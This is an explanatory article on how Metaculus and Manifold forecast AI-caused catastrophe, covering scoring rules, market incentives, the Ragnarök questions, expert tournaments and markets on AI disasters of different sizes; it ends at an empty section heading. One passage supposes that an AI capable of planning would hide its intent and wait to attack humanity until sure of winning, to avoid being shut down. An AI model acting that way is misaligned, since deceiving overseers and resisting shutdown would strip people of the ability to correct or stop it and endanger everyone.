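# Metaculus and Manifold forecasts of AI-caused catastrophe and mass deaths

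## How the two sites produce a probability, and what forecasters can gain

Metaculus and Manifold are websites where members of the public forecast future events. Each site combines the forecasts into a probability that anyone can read. Most of the questions are about ordinary matters such as elections, technology and sport. Others are about whether artificial intelligence will cause disasters, ranging from a hundred deaths to human extinction.

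Metaculus asks people for probabilities and takes a kind of average. On Manifold, people bet play money against each other, and the price of a bet serves as the probability. Both methods work best when the outcome is known soon, someone announces it, and the people who were right are rewarded, but a question about human extinction by 2100 meets none of these conditions.

### Metaculus

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the benefits and dangers of technologies like AI. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, anyone can sign up, enter a probability and explain it in the comments. Forecasters can change their probability until the question closes.

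The figure at the top of a Metaculus question page is the Community Prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. Metaculus illustrates it with three forecasters over five days. Alex forecasts 80% throughout, Bailey forecasts 60% and withdraws after the third day, and Cedar joins on the second day with 20%. The Community Prediction goes from 70% to 60% and then to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. One extreme forecast barely moves the median when many people are forecasting, but with only a handful, the result depends heavily on who takes part.

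Metaculus used to publish a second figure, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good track records and corrected for their habitual errors. It retired this figure in November 2024, and the old values now appear only in its Aggregation Explorer tool. On ordinary questions, these adjustments made little difference to accuracy. For questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107 and the Community Prediction 0.108. The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, where 0 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% earns 0.25. On the Ragnarök questions, a Metaculus series about catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity, the two predictions have differed by a factor of about three.

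Forecasters on Metaculus mostly compete for points. The points come from the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two versions. The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the question. The Baseline score compares a forecaster with a coin flip, and for a yes-or-no question it works out as

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p),

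where p is the probability given to the true answer. A forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect one would score 100. Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible score is −897. It also averages the score over the life of the question, which means that early forecasts count.

Under this formula, forecasters get the highest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For someone who believes an event is 80% likely, forecasting 80% gains 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't, an expected gain of 28. Exaggerating to 90% gains 85 or loses 232, which lowers the expected gain to 21. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". The incentive to be honest depends on the forecaster caring about the score in both outcomes.

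### Manifold

Manifold is a prediction market that runs on mana, a play currency. New users get 1,000 mana, which they cannot turn into cash. Any user can write a question, and other users buy YES or NO shares in it. According to Manifold, each correct share pays 1 mana when the question resolves, so a YES share that sells for 0.50 mana corresponds to a probability of 50%. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% expects to make 0.10 mana on each share, and so has a reason to buy.

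Buying on Manifold moves the price. The site first matches a purchase with limit orders, which are other users' standing offers to trade at a stated probability. It fills the rest from an automated market maker, a program that sells to anyone and raises the price as they buy. The more mana other people have put into the market's pool, the less a purchase of a given size shifts the probability. A trader with a lot of mana can still move the price a long way, whereas no single forecaster can do this to a Metaculus median drawn from many forecasts. Other traders can profit by pushing the price back, which helps protect against this.

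Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a Metaculus question. On Manifold, the question's creator normally resolves it and may use their own judgment, although moderators overrule creators in exceptional cases.

A Manifold market can also end as N/A, which cancels it. Manifold then returns the mana that traders put in and takes back any profit they made by selling shares. If a trader has already spent that profit, their balance can go negative. Under the older rules in Manifold's *Market details*, creators could cancel their own markets. By April 2026 only moderators and staff could do so, and Manifold was telling creators not to rely on cancellation.

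### Betting on the end of the world

A Manifold trader who buys YES on AI wiping out humanity and holds the shares is almost certain to lose, whatever the trader believes. If humanity survives, the shares are worth nothing, and if it doesn't, nobody is left to collect. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* noted one exception. The question counts only biological humans, so it would resolve YES if every human became a computer upload, and the winners could still collect.

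The NO side can collect, eventually. On Dillard, in *Markets by James Dillard*, the market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 stood at 14% in June 2026, with 814 traders. At that price, 100 NO shares cost about 86 mana and pay 100 mana some 74 years later. The yearly return is

(100 / 86)^(1/74) − 1 ≈ 0.2%.

That is the return for someone certain of being right. A trader who wanted 5% a year would pay at most about 3 mana for the same shares. So people who think 14% is absurdly high have almost no reason to spend mana lowering it.

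The missing YES payout should make the price too low, while the long wait for the NO payout lets a price that is too high survive. Nobody can tell from the price alone which effect is larger. In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, Scrooge McDuck, a Manifold user who has written several markets on AI disasters, thinks extinction markets "trade more like opinion polls" for these reasons. A reader of Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a list of such markets, calls them "mana-weighted polls", which seems about right.

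Manifold partly makes up for long waits by lending users mana against the shares they hold, so that a bet on a distant event doesn't tie up all their funds. But only ranked markets, where profits count in the site's leagues, qualify for loans. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* gives "Will all humans die by AI" as an example of a question that can never resolve. Moderators may unrank such a market and may also stop its subsidies, although they sometimes keep the subsidies if the market seems valuable.

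Metaculus forecasters don't hold shares, but they face a similar problem. Under the site's question on human extinction by 2100, a forecaster once joked that the best strategy was to enter the lowest probability allowed. A forecaster who does this gets the most points possible if humanity survives, and if it doesn't, no one will be left to see the scores.

A forecaster who believes extinction is 10% likely and says so scores 85 points if humanity survives and loses 232 if it dies out, for an expected score of 53. If the same forecaster says 0.1% instead, they score nearly 100 or lose 897, for an expected score of about zero. The honest forecast has the higher expected score, but the penalty for understating the risk applies only if everyone is dead. If humanity survives, the forecaster scores 15 points more by saying 0.1%.

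Another forecaster replied that this is a poor reason to distrust the number. By 2100, someone who forecasts today will almost certainly be dead, or the site will be gone, or they will have stopped caring about the points. A third person gave rough estimates: a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists, a 1% chance that the user is alive, and a 15% chance that such a user still cares. Multiplied together, these give about a one in ten thousand chance that the points will matter to the user. Even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh an incentive that small.

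The reply works for 2100, though its author conceded that it works less well for nearer dates. But if the points are too remote to tempt anyone into lying, they also won't make anyone think hard. Any careful thought then comes from the forecaster's own conscientiousness, which may be considerable, rather than from the scoring system.

### Ways around the missing payout

One solution is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks AI will very probably kill everyone (Econlib, 2017). Caplan pays Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky pays back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Leaving interest aside, the bet breaks even at a 50% chance of doom. Each man can spend any money he receives, but Caplan has to trust Yudkowsky to pay him thirteen years later.

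Yudkowsky took a different approach on Manifold, opening a market on whether AI would wipe out humanity by 2030 and specifying that it would resolve N/A in 2027, three years before anyone could know the answer. Someone who buys YES at 10% and sells at 20% doubles their stake and can use the profit while they are alive. Manifold takes the profit back when the market is cancelled, so the trader gains only the use of some extra mana for a few years. Only moderators and staff can now resolve a market N/A, so the planned cancellation depends on their cooperation.

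This market's design solves the payout problem by having traders bet on what later traders will pay, rather than on whether the event happens. Someone who believes the risk is 50% but expects other traders to become less worried before 2027 therefore has reason to sell.

In early 2025 Yudkowsky's market stood at 13%. A market by another user, Martin Randall, covered the same outcome before 2030, with no early cancellation, and stood at 5%. One explanation is that traders on Randall's market had an incentive to push the probability down but not up, because a YES holder could never collect and a NO holder had to wait only five years. The other is that people who follow Yudkowsky and share his fears are more likely to come across his market than Randall's. If they are also better informed about AI, the 13% could be the better forecast.

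The prices don't show which explanation is right, though other Manifold markets suggest that incentives matter. Also in early 2025, markets on AI wiping out humanity by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood at 12% to 13%, even though YES holders could not collect on those either. Randall's market had a shorter wait for payment. At 13%, a NO share in it would have returned about 2.8% a year, compared with roughly 0.2% on the market for 2100, so sellers had far more reason to push its price down. But the prices would follow the same pattern if traders believed that most of the danger falls between 2030 and 2060.

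The prices are also inconsistent in ways that traders in a working market would correct. In the comments on *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, a trader points out that this market, which counts extinction from any cause, was trading below Randall's, which counts only extinction from AI. The first probability cannot logically be lower than the second. The same trader multiplied five Metaculus forecasts, running from the arrival of human-level AI to the death of the last survivors, and got a 3.6% chance of extinction within the decade, while the forecast on Metaculus' direct question about extinction was 1.4% for the whole period to 2100.

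### What a good record can show

Both sites defend their numbers by pointing to their accuracy on questions that have resolved. That record is good in general but weaker on AI. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports Brier scores of 0.127 for the Community Prediction and 0.122 for the Metaculus Prediction across all the site's questions. For yes-or-no questions about AI, Metaculus reports 0.207 and 0.182, which are much closer to the 0.25 that someone would score by always answering 50%. Perhaps the AI questions were just harder, but the site's record on elections is still the wrong reason to trust its forecasts about AI.

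Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks that forecasting techniques that work on other subjects keep failing on AI, and that the best forecasters always underestimate how fast it advances. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI solved one within months.

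In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. Another is to calculate from a theory, as physicists do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, but no one has such a theory for AI. The last is to ask for trust based on a track record.

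Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster can have an excellent track record and still exaggerate the risk of rare disasters ten-thousandfold. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, but never goes below 1%, and so turns a one-in-a-million risk into one in a hundred. The two differ on only about 1% of questions, and by very little on each, so luck affects their scores far more than this difference does. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that finding out which forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic score like the one Metaculus uses, and around a trillion under the Brier score.

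They also suspect that the forecasts tend to be too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting, and a logarithmic score penalizes a forecast that is too low far more than one that is too high. They therefore conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such forecasts, and add that restrictions would probably increase the risk.

The argument about track records seems correct, and it undermines any claim that Metaculus's accuracy on elections is a reason to believe its extinction forecasts. The suspicion of upward bias is less well supported. Alexander's evidence suggests the opposite, at least for the speed of AI progress, which extinction forecasts partly depend on. A reader of the essay also objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor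 hold that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom, which is a political view that facts about forecasting cannot establish.

One critic of Metaculus' long-range questions raised a more general reply to their own criticism, which is that Metaculus' mistakes are easy to see because it publishes numbers. People who call the risk "serious" or "science fiction" are also making estimates, possibly worse ones, in a form that nobody can check. In an example from Narayanan and Kapoor, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They use the story to show how badly numbers communicate, but without the number nobody would have learned what she meant by optimism.

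The critic took this reply seriously but did not find it overwhelming, which seems fair. The reply is a good reason to keep publishing the forecasts, but it is no reason to think 14% is closer to the truth than 1%.

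## The Ragnarök questions and how their forecasts moved, 2018 to 2026

In October 2018 Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-founded the research group Epoch AI, started a series of Metaculus questions about the worst disasters that could happen this century. The series is named after Ragnarök, the end of the world in Norse myth, and covers nuclear war, engineered diseases, climate change, nanotechnology and AI. To get the probability that AI will kill a tenth of humanity, readers have to combine the answers to several questions.

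### How the questions fit together

Four of the questions matter for AI:

1. Will there be a global catastrophe by 2100? Besiroglu (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, defined this as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years or less.
2. If there is a global catastrophe, will it be due to AI? The forecast on this question is the AI share. It opened two days later, as part of Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018).
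3. If AI causes a catastrophe, will it become a near-extinction, in which the population falls by at least 95% within 25 years? This question joined Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) in January 2019.
4. When will the AI catastrophe happen? Metaculus' *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019) followed in June of that year.

At today's population, a global catastrophe would mean at least 800 million fewer people. Besiroglu estimates in *A Global Catastrophe This Century* that this is at least 40 times the death toll of COVID-19. A near-extinction would leave about 400 million people alive.

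All the questions except the first are conditional and are scored only if the catastrophe happens. A forecast of the AI share can therefore earn points only if the population falls by a tenth.

The probability of an AI catastrophe is the product of the first two forecasts:

P(AI catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × AI share.

In early 2025 the Community Prediction was 33% for a catastrophe and about 40% for AI being the cause if one occurred, which implies about a 13.2% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe (0.33 × 0.40). The forecast for near-extinction after an AI catastrophe was 50%, so the implied chance of near-extinction by AI was about 6.6%.

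Besiroglu applied the same method to every cause in the series and added the results to get the total risk of near-extinction. He did this, probably in late 2021, with the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to forecasters with good records. The total was 3.67%, of which AI accounted for 2.6 percentage points. Adding the risks assumes that only one of these disasters can happen, but treating them as independent gives nearly the same total, 3.64%.

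### Why the product is only a rough guide

Multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the probability that AI would be its cause is exact for one person with consistent beliefs, but not for medians. Suppose Ana thinks a catastrophe is 60% likely, mostly because of nuclear war, and that AI would be the cause in 10% of cases. Her probability of an AI catastrophe is 6%. Ben's forecasts are 30% and 40%, which gives 12%, and Chloe's are 10% and 80%, which gives 8%. The median forecasts are 30% and 40%, and their product is 12%, but the median of the three people's probabilities of an AI catastrophe is 8%.

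The people answering each Metaculus question also differ. In October 2025, the catastrophe question had 413 forecasters, the AI-share question had 433 and the near-extinction question had 304. Someone who thinks AI is the only serious danger may answer the AI questions and skip the catastrophe question.

Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, reported that the series implied a 12.16% chance of near-extinction from any cause. A reader replied with a shorter calculation that used a separate Metaculus question, which put the chance that a global catastrophe of any cause would become a near-extinction at 10%. Multiplying this by the 35% chance of a catastrophe gives 3.5%. Both calculations use Metaculus Community Predictions, but the first result is more than three times the second.

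### The record since 2018

The table below comes from copies of the question pages saved at different times. Storage dates can be misleading, as with one copy of the near-extinction question that is dated 2025 but links to news stories from October 2024. The rows are instead ordered by the number of forecasters where it is known, since that number normally only grows. The numbers in brackets are forecasters, except in the 2021 row, where they are forecasts and may include several by one person.

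| Date | Catastrophe by 2100 | AI share | Near-extinction, if AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| About spring 2021 | 24% (238) | 22% (244) | 51% (155) |
| March 2024 | 36% | – | – |
| September 2024 | – | 35% (368) | 65% |
| Autumn 2024 | 30% (347) | 37% | 68% (226) |
| About winter 2024–25 | – | 30% (384) | 45% (241) |
| Early 2025 | 33% | about 40% | 50% |
| August 2025 | 35% (398) | – | 22% |
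| October 2025 | 35% (413) | 27% (433) | 30% (304) |
| June 2026 | – | 25% (468) | – |

The date in the first row is an inference, because the copy is undated. Its 24% chance of a catastrophe matches the figure that a reader of Besiroglu's forecasts quoted in May 2021.

Multiplying across the rows gives a chance of AI catastrophe of about 5% in 2021, 11% in autumn 2024, 13% in early 2025 and 9% in October 2025. The chance of near-extinction by AI on the same dates was 2.7%, 7.5%, 6.6% and 2.8%. So by late 2025 forecasters thought an AI catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as they had in 2021, but their estimate for near-extinction by AI was about the same as in 2021.

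The 2021 figures were low compared with earlier ones. *Ragnarök series* (Besiroglu, 2019) gave an update on the results in October 2019. In September 2020, a forecaster quoted figures from the series showing that the community put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 9.7% and of near-extinction by AI at about 7.5%. If those figures are comparable with the later ones, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe roughly halved by spring 2021, and much of the later rise returned it to its earlier level.

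Other evidence also suggests that the early forecasts were unstable. In August 2019, Metaculus opened a question on when its forecast odds of an AI catastrophe would either halve or double (Metaculus, 2019). The median guess was November 2022, but the odds had halved or doubled by March 1, 2020.

The forecasters also disagree widely. In the copy of the AI share question with 384 forecasters, the middle half of them ranged from 10% to 67%. In early 2025 the range was 15% to 75%. On near-extinction it was 13% to 86%, with a median of 45%. With a range that wide, it is hard to tell what a typical forecaster believes. Some think an AI catastrophe would almost certainly kill nearly everyone, and others think it almost certainly wouldn't. They agree only slightly more about whether a catastrophe will happen at all. On that question, the middle half ranged from 10% to 60% in August 2025.

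The timing forecast has barely moved. Its median was May 2036 with 161 forecasters and October 2036 with 164. Another copy of the forecast, also with 164 forecasters, appears beside Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022). Its median is April 2036, with a quarter of the probability before mid-September 2029 and a quarter after December 2051. Combining this distribution with the October 2025 figures gives about a 2.4% chance of an AI catastrophe before mid-September 2029.

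### The Metaculus Prediction

The Metaculus Prediction was lower than the Community Prediction throughout. Besiroglu (2021), in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, later updated his post with these figures for the period to 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe, June 2022 | Catastrophe, September 2023 | Near-extinction, June 2022 | Near-extinction, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.06% | 6.16% | 1.56% | 3.39% |
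| Nuclear war | 1.87% | 2.86% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Biotechnology | 2.21% | 1.52% | 0.07% | 0.07% |

The forecast chance of an AI catastrophe doubled in fifteen months. Forecasters' views of how such a catastrophe would end changed little, since they put the chance of near-extinction at about half the chance of an AI catastrophe both times. For nuclear war, the chance of near-extinction was only about 2% of the chance of a catastrophe in 2023. This is why AI dominates the forecasts of near-extinction even though it accounts for only about half of the forecast risk of catastrophe.

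These numbers also fell before they rose. The probability of near-extinction by AI dropped from 2.6%, which Besiroglu had calculated, probably in late 2021, to 1.56% by June 2022.

It is hard to tell how far apart the Community Prediction and the Metaculus Prediction were. Dickens compared the community's 12.16% for near-extinction from any cause with a Metaculus Prediction of 3.66%. But the near-extinction column of Besiroglu's full September 2023 table adds up to exactly 3.66%, so that figure was probably almost two years old when Dickens quoted it. A better comparison comes from May 2021, when the Community Prediction for a global catastrophe was 24%. A Metaculus employee replying to Besiroglu's post said the Metaculus Prediction on the same question was lower than that but above 14%, so the two differed by less than a factor of two.

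Besiroglu thinks people should take the forecasts "at least somewhat seriously", mainly because the alternatives are no better. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he doubts that a good track record carries over to such questions and suspects that worried people are more likely to take part. He adds that worried people are more likely to keep their forecasts up to date.

### What could have moved the numbers

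News about AI seems likely to explain most of the rise in the Metaculus Prediction after 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, and the Metaculus Prediction for AI doubled over the same period. The forecast for biotechnology fell, so forecasters had not just become more pessimistic about everything. However, two readings fifteen months apart can't prove that the news caused the rise.

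News is a worse explanation for the fall. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 50% if general AI arrived between 2025 and 2030, and at 8% if it arrived between 2060 and 2100. AI kept advancing quickly through 2025 and 2026, which should therefore have pushed the AI share up. Perhaps living with powerful AI for a few years without a catastrophe reassured forecasters, but the AI share could also have fallen without anyone becoming less afraid of AI.

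The AI share can fall because other dangers grow. Between autumn 2024 and October 2025, the chance of a catastrophe from any cause rose from 30% to 35%, while the AI share fell from 37% to 27%. If the chance of an AI catastrophe had stayed at 11%, the larger total would still have cut the AI share to about 32%, which is half of the fall.

The median may also have dropped because different people took part. In the copy with 384 forecasters, a quarter of them were below 10% and half were below 30%, so perhaps 170 were below 25%. For 468 forecasters to have a median of 25%, about 234 must be below it. If about 64 of the 84 newcomers entered less than 25%, the median would have dropped from 30% to 25% without anyone changing their forecast. Even fewer newcomers would be enough, because the Community Prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts.

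The near-extinction question is even more sensitive. Its median fell from 68% to 45% as the number of forecasters grew by 15, and later rose from 26% to 30% with five more. When forecasters are split between about 10% and about 90%, a few new or revised forecasts can move the median a long way because there are few in the middle. Dickens cites a forecaster who believes that one of their comments changed the community's estimates by about 10%.

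Old forecasts have the opposite effect. A forecast of 5% entered in 2019 and never updated still counts, though its weight shrinks over time. This probably explains why the timing forecast is so steady. It had 148 forecasts in about spring 2021 and only 164 forecasters in 2025, so its median of 2036 may largely reflect what people believed before ChatGPT.

Separating these explanations would require the dated forecasts of individual users, which would show whether the same people had changed their minds. The medians and forecaster counts don't show this, so a fall from 40% to 25% is weak evidence that informed people now think AI is safer.

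### Other forecasts of the same catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute used the same 10% threshold in two projects, but it recruited forecasters rather than letting anyone answer the questions.

The first was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. They forecast alone, then in teams, and could win prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For distant questions, the tournament rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers, so it did not have to wait until 2100 to pay them.

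The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. The AI experts said 0.35%, 5% and 12%. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

Both groups' forecasts have problems, despite the superforecasters' record. About 42% of the experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material also listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%, and this may have pulled the experts towards that number. Some participants complained of superforecasters who made little effort and who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050. The superforecasters also expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, but GPT-4 had probably already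 cost about $60 million. Everyone stopped forecasting on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers its ninth survey wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The survey described different futures instead of asking only for one overall probability. In the slow future, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

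The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity died.

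A Metaculus forecast can rise because forecasters expect faster progress or because they think the same progress is more dangerous. LEAP's design separates these two reasons. For a reader who expects AI to outperform people at nearly everything by 2030, the relevant forecast is 10% rather than 2%.

The thresholds differ slightly. LEAP counts deaths among people alive at the start of a five-year period, while the Ragnarök questions require the whole population to shrink. Because about 130 million births a year offset deaths, a catastrophe spread over five years could meet LEAP's threshold without meeting Metaculus'. If this difference matters at all, it should make the Metaculus forecasts slightly lower than the others.

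| Forecast | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Catastrophe from any cause | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus community, October 2025 | 9% | 35% | 27% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% | 9.05% | 24% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 12% | – | – |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 2% | – | 30% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 10% | 15% | 67% |

The superforecasters' 24% comes from dividing their two medians, so it is as rough as the Metaculus products. LEAP used the better method of calculating AI's share for each expert and then taking the median.

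Metaculus' forecasters and the superforecasters attributed about the same share of the risk to AI, but they disagreed about the chance of a catastrophe from any cause this century. If the Metaculus community kept its AI share of 27% but adopted the superforecasters' 9% for a catastrophe from any cause, its chance of an AI catastrophe would drop from 9% to about 2.4%. Even LEAP's experts, assuming rapid progress, put the total at less than half of Metaculus' 35%. A challenge to the Metaculus figure for AI should therefore probably start with its forecast for a catastrophe from any cause.

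## Forecasts of AI disasters that kill from 100 to a billion people

The Ragnarök questions cover only disasters that kill about 800 million people or more. Smaller disasters are easier to bet on, because most traders would survive them and could collect their winnings. For this reason Scrooge McDuck, the Manifold user who compared extinction markets to opinion polls, opened sets of markets on AI disasters of different sizes. The markets in each set have the same deadline and rules and differ only in the number of deaths.

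In *The curve of AI death*, Scrooge McDuck compares a set of markets on AI disasters of different sizes to the bond market's yield curve, which shows how interest rates vary with the length of a loan. The markets' prices should likewise show how the risk varies with the size of the disaster.

### How fast the risk falls

Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* belongs to a set of eight, which had these prices on April 15, 2025:

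| Deaths before 2040, at least | Price | Ratio to the price above | Price if the ratio were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | – | 78% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 0.77 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 0.60 | 39% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 0.81 | 28% |
| 1 million | 25% | 0.86 | 20% |
| 10 million | 18% | 0.72 | 14% |
| 100 million | 16% | 0.89 | 10% |
| 1 billion | 7% | 0.44 | 7% |

The average ratio is (7/78)^(1/7), or about 0.71. In other words, a disaster ten times as deadly is only about 29% less likely.

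Scrooge McDuck expects AI disasters to follow a power law, as plagues, wars and financial crises roughly do. Under a power law,

P(at least x deaths) = C × x^(−α),

where C and α are constants. Multiplying the death toll by ten then always multiplies the probability by the same number, 10^(−α). A ratio of 0.71 corresponds to an α of about 0.15, which is a very flat curve. If α were 1, a disaster ten times as deadly would be ten times less likely, and a 78% chance of 100 deaths would imply a chance of about 1 in 13 million of a billion deaths. So even someone who is sure that AI disasters follow a power law still needs to know how steep it is.

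A probability can't exceed 100%, so the power law strictly applies to the expected number of disasters rather than the chance of at least one. Converting the prices to expected numbers, assuming disasters occur independently, gives an average ratio of about 0.65, which is not very different from the ratio without the conversion.

The prices stay close to the constant-ratio column up to 100,000 deaths. They are above it from 1 million to 100 million deaths, then fall by more than half between 100 million and a billion. Perhaps traders think a billion deaths is much less likely than 100 million. They may also doubt that Manifold would be around to pay them afterward.

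### Almost nobody or almost everybody

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects few AI disasters in the middle of this range. Commenting on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, he wrote that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. A YES trader can therefore collect only if AI kills about half a billion people and Manifold keeps running. He thought this would most likely happen if somebody used an AI short of superintelligence to create a pandemic, and wondered whether that would count. The market requires the deaths to occur in less than three months. It stood at 5% in March 2025, with seven traders.

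Another user asked him which part of his model makes AI go suddenly from killing no one to killing everyone. One possible answer is that an AI capable of planning would wait to attack until it was confident of defeating all of humanity, because a failed attack would get it shut down. There would then be few survivors. But this reasoning applies only to deliberate attacks by AI. Accidents, and attacks by people using AI, could kill any number of people.

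Scrooge McDuck describes the all-or-nothing view as a few people dying in self-driving cars and then, a few years later, everyone on Earth dying in the same second. Scrooge McDuck allows that AI disasters might be more extreme than other disasters, but thinks the arguments for such a sharp jump are too speculative to outweigh the usual pattern of other disasters. That seems right for accidents, but the pattern is a weaker guide to attacks planned by an AI, because an AI could wait until it can win and nobody does that in a plague or financial crisis.

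The April 2025 prices are closer to Scrooge McDuck's view. They were 36% for an AI disaster that kills at least 10,000 people before 2040 and 7% for one that kills at least a billion. The two prices would be nearly equal if AI disasters were all or nothing. The gap implies a 29% chance that the worst AI disaster before 2040 will kill at least 10,000 people but fewer than a billion.

This evidence is weak because the missing payout distorts the 7% price most. A commenter makes a similar point about Manifold's *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?*, where a disaster must kill 100,000 people or displace more than 10 million within a year to count. In December 2025, with 96 traders, AI stood at 13%, compared with 63% for a pandemic. The commenter suspects that 13% is too low, because an AI disaster that killed 100,000 people would quite likely kill billions, including the people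 who had bet on it. Scrooge McDuck's markets imply that the chance of this is about one in four (7/29), but their prices have the same problem.

Traders do expect some deaths well before any such disaster. Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100* is about the gap between the hundredth death caused by an AI agent and the first event that kills a billion people. In April 2026, its five traders gave an 87% chance that the gap would be longer than a year. Yudkowsky could agree with them, since a hundred people might die in accidents years before AI killed everyone.

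Rob Bensinger, who has worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that this market can resolve only after AI has killed a billion people. He proposed one that traders would probably live to see resolve, on whether AI would directly cause a dramatic disaster with at least 100 deaths before it could do all the major kinds of work in some hard science.

### A handful of traders

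The market on 10 million deaths had nine traders when its probability was 18%. With so few traders, one or two people can change the shape of the whole curve.

In early 2025, Scrooge McDuck's set of markets on disasters before 2029 gave a 56% chance of at least 10,000 deaths and a 55% chance of at least 1,000. These figures can't both be right, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. The market on 100,000 deaths had 28 traders, and the others each had fewer than 15.

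The two sets also contradict each other. A disaster before 2029 is also a disaster before 2040, yet the price for 10,000 deaths was 56% with the earlier deadline and, in April 2025, 36% with the later one. If both prices had held on the same day, a trader could have bought 100 YES shares for 2040 and 100 NO shares for 2029 for about 80 mana. At least one bet would have won, guaranteeing the trader at least 100 mana.

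Market forecasts of a million deaths vary just as much. Manifold's *Will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* stood at 10% on April 8, 2025, a week before Scrooge McDuck's market stood at 25% for the same deadline. The 10% market's stricter rules about what counts could explain the gap, but it also had only three traders.

More recent prices come from markets that are just as small. In February 2026, the eight traders on Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* put the chance of a million deaths before 2040 at 15%. They put 14% on 2045 to 2049, 11% on 2050 to 2074, 31% on 2075 to 2099, and 22% on it not happening this century. This pattern is hard to explain with any theory of AI risk.

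Manifold's *[MIT AI Risk Initiative] Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths*, which runs to the end of 2035, stood at 73% in February 2026, with six traders. That is higher than Scrooge McDuck's 60% for 2040, but the MIT market adds up deaths over many years, including those caused by a fleet of self-driving cars.

In October 2024, Samotsvety, a group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, estimated a 10% chance that AI would directly cause more than a million deaths in a single year within the next ten years. At a constant rate, that would be about 15% over fifteen years, compared with Scrooge McDuck's 25%.

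The six forecasters who answered disagreed widely, giving 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Samotsvety got its 10% figure by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 9.7%. The simple average is 17%.

The forecaster at 40% explained the calculation. It starts from a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and puts the chance of a million deaths at 70% if superintelligence arrives and 20% if it doesn't:

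0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40.

This forecaster counted wars fought with AI. Samotsvety's categories overlap by design, so a biological weapon invented by AI and used in a third world war would count in the AI, biological weapons and world war categories. The 10% is therefore closer to the chance of a disaster in which AI plays a large part than to the chance of one caused by AI acting on its own.

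### Deaths or dollars

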